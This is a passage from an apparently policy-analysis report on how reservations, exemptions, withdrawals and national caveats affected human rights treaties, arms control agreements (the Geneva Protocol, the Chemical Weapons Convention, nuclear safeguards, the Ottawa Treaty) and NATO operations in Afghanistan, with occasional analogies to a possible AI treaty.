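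The practice developed gradually. Finland's early objection to Libya's reservation stated only that the convention would still enter into force between the two states. By the time it objected to Niger's reservations, Finland had added that the convention would operate without those reservations. Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic and Latvia have since used similar wording, and Pakistan has used it against India under the civil and political rights covenant. Finland has not always used it, and left it out of its objection to Qatar.

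Denmark also rejects the usual deadline for objecting to reservations that international law does not permit, and maintains that no time limit applies. An older United Nations table lists a Danish objection from March 1998 to Algeria's CEDAW reservations, 22 months after Algeria joined.

The formula is attractive because it does not reward the reserving state. But that state is unlikely to agree to it, and one government's declaration cannot settle the matter for both. The International Law Commission's presumption in favour of severance gives the formula some support.

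Norway would also find it hard to test its claim against Niger in court. Article 29 would have let Norway take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, but Niger has a reservation to that article. Norway did not object to that reservation because the convention permits it. The two governments can therefore disagree indefinitely about whether Niger owes the duties in Article 2.

### What an unsuccessful objection can still do

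A government that objects to a reservation cannot be treated as having accepted it through silence. This matters when a state rewrites an old reservation without reducing it much. In August 2016 Bahrain changed the wording of its CEDAW reservations. It narrowed one of them, but Articles 2 and 16 remained subject to Sharia, and Bahrain described the changes as editorial. Canada, Germany and the Netherlands objected to the new version, so Bahrain cannot argue that they accepted it.

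Objections can also press a state to explain its reservation. Austria declined to make a final assessment of Saudi Arabia's general reservation to CEDAW without more information. It would not consider the reservation admissible unless Saudi Arabia showed, through clarification or later practice, that the reservation was compatible with the convention's purpose. An AI treaty could make it standard procedure to require the same showing for vague national security exemptions.

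The reasons governments give for objecting may be useful to a court or committee years later. In many objections to CEDAW reservations, governments identify the same articles as essential, which is evidence of what the parties think the convention is for. The evidence is incomplete because most of the 189 parties have never objected. Some may agree with the reservations, while others may lack the staff to study them or prefer not to offend a partner.

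Objections may also deter states from making reservations in the first place. A government that expects criticism from 20 others might drop a reservation while its lawyers are still drafting it. The UN would have no record of that decision, so a study of withdrawals would miss it.

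## What have military exceptions done to arms control treaties?

Military exceptions have done the most damage when many states claimed the same one. Reservations to the 1925 Geneva Protocol turned its ban on chemical warfare into a promise not to use chemical weapons first. But a US exception to chemical weapons inspections has had little visible effect so far, and an exception for nuclear submarines went unused for about fifty years. The landmine convention allows no reservations, and five states left it in the winter of 2025–26.

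### The Geneva Protocol and the right to retaliate

According to NTI, an organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, the Geneva Protocol began as a US proposal at a 1925 conference on the arms trade to ban the export of poison gas for use in war. France suggested banning its use, and Poland proposed adding bacteriological weapons. The resulting text prohibits the use of these weapons in war, but states may still develop, produce and store them, and no inspector checks what they do.

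Many governments joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol with a two-part reservation. The protocol would bind them only towards other parties, and it would stop binding them towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke the rules. The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) gives the typical wording. The first part added little, because the protocol was already a contract among its parties. The second part kept the right to retaliate with gas against a gas attack. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* concludes that the reservations and the contractual form together made the protocol a no-first-use agreement.

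The words about allies made the exception wider than simple retaliation. If one state in a coalition of five used gas, an enemy with this reservation could use gas against all five, including the four that had obeyed the rule. The enemy would also have to decide in the middle of a war whether a report of a gas attack was true. The protocol gave nobody else the job of checking, so in practice the reservation was close to a self-judging exception.

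France reserved a right to retaliate when it ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1926, and the Soviet Union and Britain did the same within four years. NTI describes the states that made such reservations as "a sizeable fraction" of the parties, which now number 146 according to AMPEID's reference page *Geneva Protocol*. The similar wording of the reservations suggests that governments borrowed from one another, but each also had its own reason to make one, since a threat to retaliate may deter the first attack. The competition clauses in some AI companies' safety frameworks similarly make one adopter's restraint depend on another's.

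The reservations gave governments a respectable reason to keep stocks of gas, because a right to retaliate with gas is useless without them. Russia and the United States later declared about 40,000 and 28,000 tonnes of chemical weapons for destruction. The reservations probably did not cause most of this stockpiling, since the protocol would have allowed both arsenals even without them, and the United States built most of its arsenal before it joined in 1975.

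The ban on first use held in some wars but not in others. The main armies in Europe had large stocks of gas during the Second World War but did not use them on the battlefield, although fear of retaliation may explain this better than the law does. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, though all four countries were parties to the protocol. Iraq had the usual reservation, but it did not apply because Iran had not used gas first. In that case, the protocol's lack of enforcement did more harm than the exception.

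The Trench reports that most of the states that made these reservations have since withdrawn them, and NTI links many of the withdrawals to two later treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban possession under any circumstances, so a party cannot lawfully keep these weapons for retaliation, whatever its enemies do. Even so, governments were slow to withdraw their reservations. Britain gave up its right to retaliate with biological weapons in 1991, 16 years after the biological convention took effect, and kept its chemical reservation for roughly another decade.

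The reservations thus remained in place after they had lost their purpose, like the obsolete ones in human rights treaties. Two stricter treaties closed the exception, and the second came into force more than 70 years after the protocol.

### An American exception to chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bars reservations to its articles. It also lets any party ask for a "challenge inspection" of any place in another party's territory. The inspected state cannot refuse, though it can protect secrets by covering equipment or limiting where inspectors go. The treaty's executive council can stop a frivolous or abusive request by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

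The U.S. Congress wrote an exception into the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. The clause, now in the U.S. Code, lets the president deny a request to inspect any American facility after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. This is a low threshold, since almost any visit to a military laboratory might pose some threat. The denial must be consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons, but the president also decides whether it is.

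Another provision stops inspectors from sending chemical samples out of the country for analysis. This matters most when governments distrust each other. If inspectors find suspicious traces at an American plant, a laboratory in the United States has to test them, and a rival government may not believe a clean result, just as Washington might doubt one from a laboratory in Moscow.

These provisions have some of the effect of a forbidden reservation. A president who used them to turn inspectors away would still put the United States in breach of the treaty. But because the exception was in a statute rather than a reservation, the other parties had no set period in which to object and no treaty procedure for doing so.

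The law passed partly by accident. Senators added the disputed sections in committee, and supporters of the convention planned to get them revised when the House and Senate negotiated a final text. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), that negotiation never happened because Congress put the bill unchanged into a large spending act in October 1998.

Before the law passed, Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* accused Congress of undercutting an American achievement by trying to weaken the treaty's verification provisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* says the law's provisions "may also provide an excuse for other nations to adopt similar positions".

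That was a prediction, and it does not show that any state followed the American example. Imitation would be hard to detect, because no party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so no government had occasion to refuse one. A government also doesn't need a special law to refuse. The American exception may have discouraged requests, since a state that received one could have cited the exception to justify refusing. But governments had other reasons not to request an inspection, such as the embarrassment of accusing a country and finding nothing.

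The ban on possessing chemical weapons has fared better than the critics' warnings might suggest. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both under international inspection. Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013, but not because of the American law. The exception lets the president refuse inspectors access to a secret site that another government suspects. Enforcing the treaty has not yet required such access in the United States, but the power to refuse it could matter a great deal if a serious accusation ever arises.

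### Uranium for submarines

Nuclear safeguards have a different kind of exception, open to every state from the start. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the nuclear material they use in peaceful activities. A submarine reactor is military but not a weapon, so the treaty does not forbid it.

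InDepthNews traces the exception mainly to Italy and West Germany. Both intervened over the gap during the treaty negotiations of 1967 and 1968, and both then helped to write paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model safeguards agreement. That paragraph lets a state take nuclear material out of inspection for a military use other than weapons. The state has to take several steps:

- It tells the IAEA about the activity and makes clear that using the material this way breaks no promise to keep it for peaceful purposes, such as one made to a supplier.
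- It promises not to use the material in nuclear weapons while inspections are suspended.
- It agrees with the IAEA on when inspections stop and restart, and on how it will report the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material.

Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use, for example when the state removes spent fuel from the submarine and puts it in civilian storage. The IAEA has to agree to the timing, the procedures and the reports, so the exception is narrower than a blanket defence exclusion. But the IAEA does not approve the military activity, and it can't ask whether the state needs a submarine or how the reactor uses its fuel. The state need not give it any classified information about the reactor.

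A state could declare uranium for a submarine and put some of it into a bomb. A paper critical of Australia's submarine plans, which the IAEA circulated, estimates that the plans involve about four tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for 160 nuclear explosives. That is 25 kilograms for each device, so a state that hid less than one per cent of the total would have enough for one.

No state used paragraph 14 for decades, mostly because nuclear submarines are expensive and difficult to build. Canada announced plans for a fleet in 1987 and dropped them two years later. Brazil began work in the late 1970s and still has no finished submarine. Few states were able to test the rule, so this history does not show that it was safe. A similar exception for military AI would probably be used sooner, since copying software costs far less than building a reactor.

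That changed in 2021, when Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS partnership to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The three countries' agreement (UK government, 2024) records that Australia intends to make an arrangement with the IAEA under Article 14 of Australia's safeguards agreement, which follows paragraph 14 of the model agreement. Australia gave the IAEA preliminary designs for its new facilities in March 2023 (IAEA, 2024). Australia is to receive complete submarines and then welded power units with the fuel already inside, so it would not handle loose uranium.

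Talks on the arrangement were still under way in June 2025, according to the UK government's *Australia's naval nuclear propulsion* (2025). China has campaigned against the project, and its mission in Vienna organised a workshop in April 2025 on how the project would affect safeguards. The partners answered in the UK government's *UK right of reply on behalf of AUKUS partners* (2025) that the treaty's drafters had foreseen naval propulsion. They are right about the history, but that doesn't settle how much the IAEA should be able to check.

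Brazil is working under a different text, its agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and the two countries' joint inspection agency. Article 13 of that agreement 

allows "special procedures" for nuclear propulsion, and Brazil is developing its own low-enriched fuel. A separate report by the IAEA (2024) describes a proposal it tailored for Brazil, which would protect sensitive information while giving assurance that nobody diverted the material. In the 2025 statement *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna welcomed Brazil's talks with the IAEA and defended every member's right to hold such talks in confidence. Australia and Brazil both want to use an exception for naval propulsion, so they share an interest in keeping its terms flexible.

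South Korea joined Brazil and Australia in seeking nuclear-powered submarines in October and November 2025. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, argues that all three programmes will exploit critical weaknesses in the safeguards system and use several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium. Brazil started decades before Australia, so South Korea's decision looks more like imitation than Brazil's does. But South Korea has a nuclear-armed neighbour that is building submarines, so it might have wanted its own whatever Australia did.

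In February 2026 Rauf still described the damage as yet to come. All three countries have kept their promise not to build weapons. Whether the exception weakens that promise will depend heavily on the first arrangement, since later applicants will ask for terms at least as loose. If Australia accepts checks when the power units arrive and when the fuel is removed, the IAEA can insist on similar checks in a state it trusts less.

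### The landmine convention, where no reservation was possible

The 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines, often called the Ottawa Treaty, goes furthest in ruling out exceptions. Its parties may "never under any circumstances" use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines, and they cannot make reservations. They have four years to destroy stocks and ten years to clear mined land, according to *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) by ICBL-CMC, the campaign that promoted the ban.

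Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), citing the Landmine Monitor, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 by 2024. Russia, China and the United States never joined the treaty.

Some members gained a little flexibility by interpreting the treaty's terms. The UN Treaty Collection's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* includes declarations from seven states, including Canada, Poland and the United Kingdom, that joining military operations with a non-party that uses mines is not in itself forbidden assistance. Australia added that "use" means physically laying mines and does not include benefiting incidentally from mines that someone else has laid. These statements don't let anyone lay a mine, but they work much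 like the interoperability clause that drafters later wrote into the cluster munitions convention.

A government that wanted its own anti-personnel mines could not get them by reinterpreting the Ottawa Treaty. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that their countries would leave the treaty, citing a greater military threat to NATO members that border Russia and Belarus (Baltic Sentinel, *Baltic states and Poland withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on anti-personnel mines*). Finland's parliament later voted 157 to 18 to withdraw (Opanasenko, *Finland to withdraw from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*).

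| State | Ratified or acceded | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | May 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | May 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | July 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | January 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | December 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The withdrawals have led to plans for new mines. Finland destroyed about a million mines after it joined the treaty, and it now plans to acquire a million new ones (Overton, *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, 2026). Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Finland and Poland plan to manufacture millions of mines between them.

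The other parties to the Mine Ban Treaty could do little about the withdrawals, which were lawful. According to Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, more countries have left it than any other humanitarian disarmament treaty. At their annual meeting in December 2025, the parties expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said this was too weak. *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) notes that the European Union had reaffirmed its common position in support of the treaty as recently as April 2025, when all its members were still parties.

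### Ukraine's claimed suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way. A withdrawal normally takes effect six months after notice, but a state that is in an armed conflict at that point stays bound until the conflict ends. Ukraine instead declared that it had suspended the convention from 17 July 2025, in accordance with the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, *Ukraine*, 2025). In its parliament, 299 deputies voted for a suspension until Russia's aggression stops completely (Bereziuk, *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*).

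Ukraine's foreign ministry defended leaving the Ottawa Convention by arguing that Ukraine had kept to it for 20 years while Russia, which never joined, gained a battlefield advantage by using mines on a large scale (Ukrinform, *MFA explains Ukraine's decision to withdraw from Ottawa Convention*).

Ukraine's legal case for suspending the mine ban treaty is weak. Practice Source's *Ukraine Symposium* points out that Russia never joined the treaty, so its use of mines cannot be a breach that would justify suspension. Russian membership would not have changed this, because the Vienna Convention does not let states respond to a breach by suspending a humanitarian treaty's protections for people.

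Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the states that formally objected to Ukraine's suspension of the convention. The Swiss government had decided on 15 October that a suspension would be incompatible with international law, according to Counter-IED Report's *Switzerland submits objection to Ukraine’s suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). The December meeting then affirmed that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and called on Ukraine to keep engaging with the other parties. The parties were firmer with Ukraine, which was under invasion, than with the five states that had left in peacetime, presumably because only Ukraine claimed a right that the convention does not contain.

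Their decision kept the convention's text intact but did not stop Ukraine from using mines. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reported growing signs that Ukraine was using them, though the scale was unclear. The 2026 edition found that Ukraine had been using mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Mine Action Review's *Ukraine* calls Ukraine's use, production and stockpiling of mines the most serious violations in the convention's history, but stresses that Russia uses mines on a far greater scale. As of August 2026, Ukraine had not given formal notice of withdrawal.

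### Did the strict rule protect the ban or push states out?

One argument against the strict rule is that the five departing states only wanted mines for defence against Russia and Belarus. If the convention had allowed a reservation for that, Finland might have kept its duties to help mine survivors, report every year and transfer no mines to others. Instead, it had to leave the convention, which ended all of those duties. Its government promises to keep supporting mine clearance abroad, but this is now a policy that the next government can drop.

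The rule is meant to keep members in the treaty when the ban matters most, but it may also have brought some withdrawals forward. Because a state at war cannot leave, one that fears an invasion has to leave before it starts. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states did so. Ukraine waited, and it cannot leave while it is at war.

Almost every government describes its mines as defensive, so a reservation for use against an invader would have covered most of the mines that armies lay in wars between states. The Geneva Protocol shows how readily governments take up such a clause. The convention might have gained more members but bound them mainly in peacetime. *Adhering to bans on mines only in peace time will not work* (Global Issues, 2025) reports that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, made this objection in July 2025.

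Leaving a treaty is also harder than filing a reservation. Each of the five governments had to defend its decision in public, give six months' notice and face criticism from allies. So far no country outside Russia's neighbourhood has left. The convention had 166 parties before the five withdrew and has 162 now, including Lebanon, which has since joined. The threat from Russia alone does not explain who left. Norway, like Finland, borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it stayed in to preserve the stigma against mines, according to Dawn.

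But the number of members overstates the convention's effect. The states that left were among those most likely to need mines, and a ban prevents very little if it keeps only the states with no use for the weapon. Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Mine Convention Withdrawals* observes that the end of the Cold War, which had threatened large-scale land war, helped governments agree on the ban. Some may have accepted it because they no longer expected to fight that kind of war.

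The stigma has also weakened outside the treaty. According to Abramson, the United States had largely kept to the ban without joining, apart from an isolated use in Afghanistan in 2002 and its transfers to Ukraine in 2024. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the geographic limits on American use. A reservation clause would not have prevented this, since the United States was never a party. His decision suggests that the same change in the threat from other armies, or in how governments see it, might have broken a looser treaty as well.

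The strict rule probably kept the meaning of the ban clear but lost it some members. Anyone can tell which 162 states have promised never to use these mines, and that Ukraine is breaking that promise. Under the Geneva Protocol, an observer in 1930 would have had to read a state's reservation and find out who had used gas first to tell whether that state had broken its promise.

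## What did national caveats do to NATO's force in Afghanistan?

Caveats left NATO's commanders in Afghanistan with far fewer troops for urgent or dangerous tasks than the size of the force suggested. They also made it easier for hesitant governments to send troops at all.

The International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) started in Kabul at the end of 2001 under a United Nations mandate. NATO took it over in August 2003 and extended it across the country in 2005 and 2006. By March 2010 it had more than 86,000 troops from over 40 countries, according to Voice of America (2010). A government in ISAF could refuse a task and stay in the force, unlike a party to the landmine convention, which had to leave the treaty if it wanted its own mines.

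### What a government hands over

A government that contributes troops to a NATO operation keeps "full command" of them, which includes the power to bring them home. It gives the multinational commander a narrower authority, usually called operational control, to assign the troops tasks within agreed limits. *The politics of multinational military operations* (Mello and Saideman, 2019) describes this transfer as conditional and temporary. Voters still hold the government responsible for what its soldiers do.

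A contributing government first chooses what to send. An official Norwegian inquiry found that smaller contributors mainly supplied "building blocks" for an American-led strategy and were mostly free to choose which ones. The contributing government then gives its senior officer instructions, including any caveats. During the operation, the officer who holds the country's red card can refuse an order that conflicts with those instructions.

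The red card also covers orders nobody foresaw. In June 1999, at the end of the Kosovo war, Russian troops moved to take control of Pristina airport. NATO's supreme commander in Europe, the American general Wesley Clark, ordered British troops to block the runways. *NATO at War* recounts that his British subordinate, General Mike Jackson, refused, and that Clark appealed in vain to Britain's chief of defence.

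A commander may not even control troops from his own country. When the Canadian general Rick Hillier led ISAF in 2004, he had to ask a Canadian colonel for permission to use Canadian soldiers. The colonel's rules were so strict that Hillier called the battalion "CAN'T BAT", a pun on its NATO abbreviation, CANBAT.

### Kinds of caveat

In *National restrictions in multinational military operations*, Mello (2019) sorts caveats by area, task and decision procedure. Restrictions on time make a useful fourth group. ISAF had all four:

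- **Place.** German troops mostly had to stay in the north, and France kept its main contingent in Kabul until 2008.
- **Time.** The Institute for the Study of War lists refusals to fight at night or after snowfall.
- **Task.** Some contingents could use force only in self-defence. Others would not carry Afghan personnel in their helicopters.
- **Permission.** In early 2004, Canadian officers needed approval from Ottawa for any operation that might expose their troops to greater risk. The answer could take 24 hours or more.

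Governments declared only some of these caveats to NATO. Saideman and Auerswald describe "soft caveats", which units impose on themselves because they fear a political backlash at home. A government can hardly declare a soft caveat in advance, since it has not ordered one.

Even without a caveat, a government can limit what its troops do by sending too little equipment. German troops, for example, had few armoured helicopters, which restricted them regardless of their orders.

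Officers also broke caveats. Colonel Roger Housen, who led the Belgian contingent in 2003 and 2004, had to travel to the dangerous Panjshir Valley to collect heavy weapons from Afghan factions. Belgian rules restricted his soldiers to Kabul airport and ISAF headquarters, no ally would provide an escort, and his defence minister refused to make an exception. Housen took Belgian soldiers anyway. *NATO at War* explains that the government had no procedure for checking compliance and would have found out only if someone had died.

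### How many caveats were there?

Nobody has published a reliable yearly count of the caveats. Many were secret, and researchers do not agree on what counts as one. *Conceptualizing caveats for political research* (Fermann and Frost-Nielsen, 2018) proposes comparing each country's rules with the coalition's rules of engagement, which set out when soldiers may use force. Limits on tasks and movement would be counted separately, as indirect restrictions.

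Sources disagree about which countries had no caveats. GPS Daily lists only the United States, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, but Saideman and Auerswald rate Dutch caveats as medium and Danish and Polish ones as loose.

| Period | Estimate | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | About 50 | Caveats, as estimated by General James Jones, then NATO's supreme commander in Europe | Institute for the Study of War |
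| 2006–2008 | 50 to 80 | Known restrictions, from statements by two senior NATO officers | Saideman and Auerswald |
| Before an 18-month effort to reduce them | 83 | Caveats "against any fighting", as recalled in 2009 by Jones's successor, General John Craddock | GPS Daily |
| About 2009 | Nearly half of the force | Troops with any form of caveat | Institute for the Study of War |
| 2002–2012 | About a quarter of the force | Troops constrained by caveats | *Fighting against allies* |
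| 2002–2012 | More than 200 | All caveats identified over the whole period | *Fighting against allies* |

The figure of more than 200 adds up ten years of restrictions, so it does not show a rising trend from the earlier figures of 50 and 83. In a force of 60,000, roughly its size in 2009, the two estimates of the share of troops under restrictions imply about 30,000 and about 15,000 troops. Much of this difference may come from one estimate using a broader definition of a caveat.

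The share of troops under caveats is a more useful measure than the number of caveats, since one ban on leaving the north could affect 4,000 soldiers, while five bans on a small medical team might affect 50. *Fighting against allies* found that the share stayed at a quarter. If so, the number of restricted troops grew with the whole force, from about 8,000 in late 2006 to more than 21,000 in March 2010.

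### Five contingents and a night attack

Suppose insurgents attack a patrol at 11 pm, and it needs help by 1 am. Five contingents of 200 soldiers are close enough to arrive in time, but the patrol is outside all their areas.

| Contingent | Restriction | Declared to the commander? | Can it help by 1 am? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Does not apply | Yes |
| B | Must stay in its own area | Yes | No |
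| C | No operations in the dark | Yes | No, it has to wait for dawn |
| D | Must ask its capital before leaving its area, which takes six hours | Yes | No, the answer comes at 5 am |
| E | Must avoid operations likely to cause casualties | No | No, its officer plays the red card |

Based on the declared caveats, the commander expects 400 of the 1,000 soldiers nearby to be available, but only the 200 in contingent A can go. The commander may also lose time by calling E first.

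Together the restrictions take away four fifths of the force, though no single one takes away more than a fifth. Craddock described the same effect in the Associated Press article *In war-by-coalition, allies can be 'first enemy'* (2009), saying that each caveat seemed reasonable at first but that they built on one another until they began to "sink the ship".

With a day's notice and a task in daylight, C can go, D has time to get permission, and the commander has 600 soldiers. Caveats therefore do more harm in emergencies, when allies depend on one another most, than in planned, routine work.

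### The restrictions commanders found most damaging

Limits on movement caused the best-known failure, at Meymana in 2006. Germany's was the main contingent that could not leave its area to help the Norwegians. The British, who were then moving into Helmand in the south, eventually sent a relief force, in what a senior American general called "a near thing".

The same limits hampered the training of the Afghan army. NATO placed teams of 30 to 40 soldiers in Afghan battalions to advise them and arrange artillery and air support. When a battalion trained by Germans moved out of the north to fight elsewhere, its German advisers stayed behind, so the Afghans lost that help when they were likely to need it.

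*Fighting against allies* singles out bans on combat, which stopped even the countries leading the northern and western regions from carrying out all the operations needed to protect Afghans. The thesis concludes that caveats delayed progress and helped the insurgents. It makes a strong case that caveats divided the force, but their effect on the course of the war is harder to show because nobody can observe the same campaign without them. *NATO at War* also points to the opium trade, Pakistan and President Hamid Karzai as causes of NATO's difficulties.

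Caveats also caused resentment, because a rule that keeps one country's troops in a quieter area leaves the dangerous work to others. By the end of 2009 Canada had lost 138 soldiers, with a contingent of 2,830, and Germany had lost 29, with a contingent of 4,245. Relative to contingent size, Canada's losses were about seven times Germany's. This difference does not measure the effect of caveats alone, because Canada had taken on Kandahar, one of the most dangerous provinces.

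### Why some governments imposed more caveats

Saideman and Auerswald offer the most detailed explanation. For their 2012 article, they conducted about 85 interviews with officials and officers, compared Canada, France and Germany, and rated the caveats of 16 large contingents. Their later book drew on more than 250 interviews, according to Carleton University's *NATO in Afghanistan*.

They argue that in coalition governments, the parties least keen on a mission demand caveats as a condition of their support. A president or a single-party government has more freedom, so the caveats depend largely on the person in charge. Leaders who care most about a mission's outcome impose few caveats, and those who care most about how their troops behave impose more.

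The ratings give this theory some support. Of the eight countries in the coalition group, four had tight caveats, three had medium ones and only Denmark had loose ones. Among the other eight, five had loose caveats by 2009. But the coalition group includes Turkey, where a single party had governed since 2002. Moving Turkey to the other group leaves three countries with tight caveats in each, though loose ones are still much more common outside the coalition group.

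In Canada, the limits on troops depended partly on who led the armed forces. General Ray Henault, who headed them until 2005, told the researchers that his decisions reflected the scandal of 1993, when Canadian soldiers beat a Somali prisoner to death. His successor, Hillier, had found the caveats frustrating in Kabul, and under him commanders could usually act first and explain later.

This part of the theory is less well tested, because Saideman and Auerswald developed it from their interviews and then used the same interviews to support it. To test it further, other researchers would need to apply it to leaders whose decisions did not help shape it.

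Frost-Nielsen's 2017 study of why states use caveats covers NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya rather than the war in Afghanistan. It compares Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway, and considers three explanations: political bargaining at home, relations with allies, and leaders' fear of risk. According to Mello, each explanation fits at least one of the countries. Frost-Nielsen concludes that domestic politics helps explain whether a government imposes caveats, and that outside pressure explains what kind it chooses. Three countries are too few to establish this firmly, but if it is right, allies who complain about a caveat are more likely to get it reworded than removed.

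### The Riga pledges

NATO's leaders tried to reduce the caveats at a summit in Riga in November 2006. ISAF then had 32,000 troops in 37 national contingents, according to OODA Loop (2006). Some governments relaxed their rules, and the allies agreed to help one another in an emergency, whatever their usual restrictions. NATO's secretary general, Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, said that about 26,000 of the troops had become more usable.

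The emergency promise addressed cases like Meymana, but it did not remove the need for permission. In the invented example, B could now leave its area in an emergency, but it would still arrive too late if its defence minister took three hours to agree that the situation was an emergency.

Complaints about caveats continued after Riga. In January 2008 Dell Dailey, a senior State Department official, said that caveats, rather than a lack of capability, limited NATO's effectiveness, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *It Boils Down To Rules of Engagement*. Several Canadian officers said that a French training team and its Afghan battalion arrived about 24 hours late for an important operation in the south that summer because the French needed permission from Paris.

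Some countries loosened their caveats, but it is not clear that the Riga summit was the reason. Canada relaxed its rules in 2005, before the summit. France moved a battalion from Kabul to the more dangerous province of Kapisa in 2008, under a new president, Nicolas Sarkozy, who wanted more influence in NATO.

### Germany before and after Kunduz

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, had to approve the Afghan mission every year. The mandate capped the number of troops and largely confined them to the north, although the defence minister could allow temporary moves elsewhere. The defence ministry added further limits because it expected parliament to want them.

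One of these limits was Germany's ban on lethal force "unless an attack is taking place or is imminent". German soldiers could return fire during an ambush but had to stop once the attackers retreated, even to a better position. The Atlantic Council reports that the soldiers were not allowed to describe their actions as an "attack".

Germany began loosening its caveats before the Kunduz airstrike. In April 2009, as American operations in the south pushed insurgents north, the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, lifted some restrictions on offensive operations and heavy weapons. The government kept this from parliament, and members of the Bundestag's defence committee learned of it only in July.

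On 4 September 2009, a German colonel near Kunduz called in American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that insurgents had stolen. *NATO at War* reports that the strike killed more than a hundred civilians. Tight limits on what German soldiers could do on the ground did not stop the colonel from ordering one of the deadliest strikes of the war.

Saideman and Auerswald think German troops probably became cautious again in practice, even if the rules stayed looser. If so, the caution did not last. In February 2010 the government described the fighting as an armed conflict under international law, and the Bundestag raised the troop limit from 4,500 to 5,350. That autumn German soldiers fought in a planned offensive near Kunduz, though they still operated mainly in the north.

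### What governments and NATO gained

NATO makes decisions by consensus, so a government that feared being forced into combat could have blocked a mission. *NATO at War* argues that governments would vote against most operations if every member had to take part in all of them. The right to refuse tasks made agreement easier and brought in troops who could do useful work. The French move to Kapisa, for example, freed American units to go south, where commanders needed them most.

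It is less clear whether these troops were worth their restrictions. The Atlantic Council, citing the journalist Arnaud de Borchgrave, reports that Craddock would gladly have gone without reinforcements if the allies had dropped their caveats. In the invented example, a commander who insisted on contingents without caveats might have only A. This would make no difference on the night of the attack, but the commander would have 800 fewer soldiers to guard bases and patrol by day.

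Caveats may also have helped governments keep troops in Afghanistan. The Dutch government fell in 2010 in a dispute over the mission, and the Netherlands withdrew its main force that year. Canada ended its combat mission in 2011. Germany, with much tighter rules, stayed until 2021. Its lower losses probably made this easier, but they were lower partly because it kept its troops in the north.

Some caveats enforced legal or moral limits that the common rules did not. Mello notes that the German constitution allows the armed forces to use force only for defensive purposes. Canada's early rules required approval from home for missions that might harm civilians. Seeking approval could delay an operation, but it also gave someone away from the fighting a chance to stop a dangerous one.

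In August 2010, ISAF's commander also stressed restraint in new guidance on the "disciplined use of force", which the ICRC has published in part. Lower-ranking commanders could not make the guidance stricter without his approval. This helped keep the rules consistent within the military chain of command, but governments could still impose their own limits on the troops they sent.

### What declaring caveats could solve

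In November 2005 the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together legislators from member states, called for fewer caveats and above all for an end to undeclared ones. It reasoned that planners can allow for a restriction if they know about it.

When countries declared their caveats, NATO could assign their troops to suitable work. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the historian Sean Maloney said caveats were a "huge problem" in Kabul in 2004 but considered them a legitimate form of national control. He said that countries that did not want to fight in the south later served elsewhere.

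This worked only as long as the dangerous areas stayed the same. Germany was responsible for a fairly calm region, and in 2009 the war moved there. The German declaration, written for peacekeeping, was then poorly suited to what the troops needed to do, and changing it meant going back to the politicians who had agreed to it.

In the invented example, if E had declared its restriction, the commander would have known before the patrol set out that only 200 soldiers could help it at night. The commander could have moved A closer, sent the patrol in daylight or cancelled it. Once the attack began, an accurate list of caveats would have prevented a wasted call to E, but A would still have had to go alone.

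## How do allies bound by different rules operate together?

Allies bound by different rules usually keep them and try to agree in advance on how far each may help the others. One article of the Convention on Cluster Munitions does this, but the parties disagree about what it allows. For equipment and procedures, NATO lets each ally declare which parts of a common standard it will not follow. NATO's AI principles do not settle what one ally may do with a target that another ally's system has picked.

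### What Article 21 permits

Cluster munitions open in the air and scatter smaller bombs over a wide area. Many of these fail to explode and, like landmines, remain dangerous. The convention banning them has 112 parties, according to Humanity & Inclusion. The United States is not one of them, but Britain, Canada, Germany and many of its other allies are. Soldiers from these allies may therefore fight beside Americans who have a weapon the allies have promised never to use.

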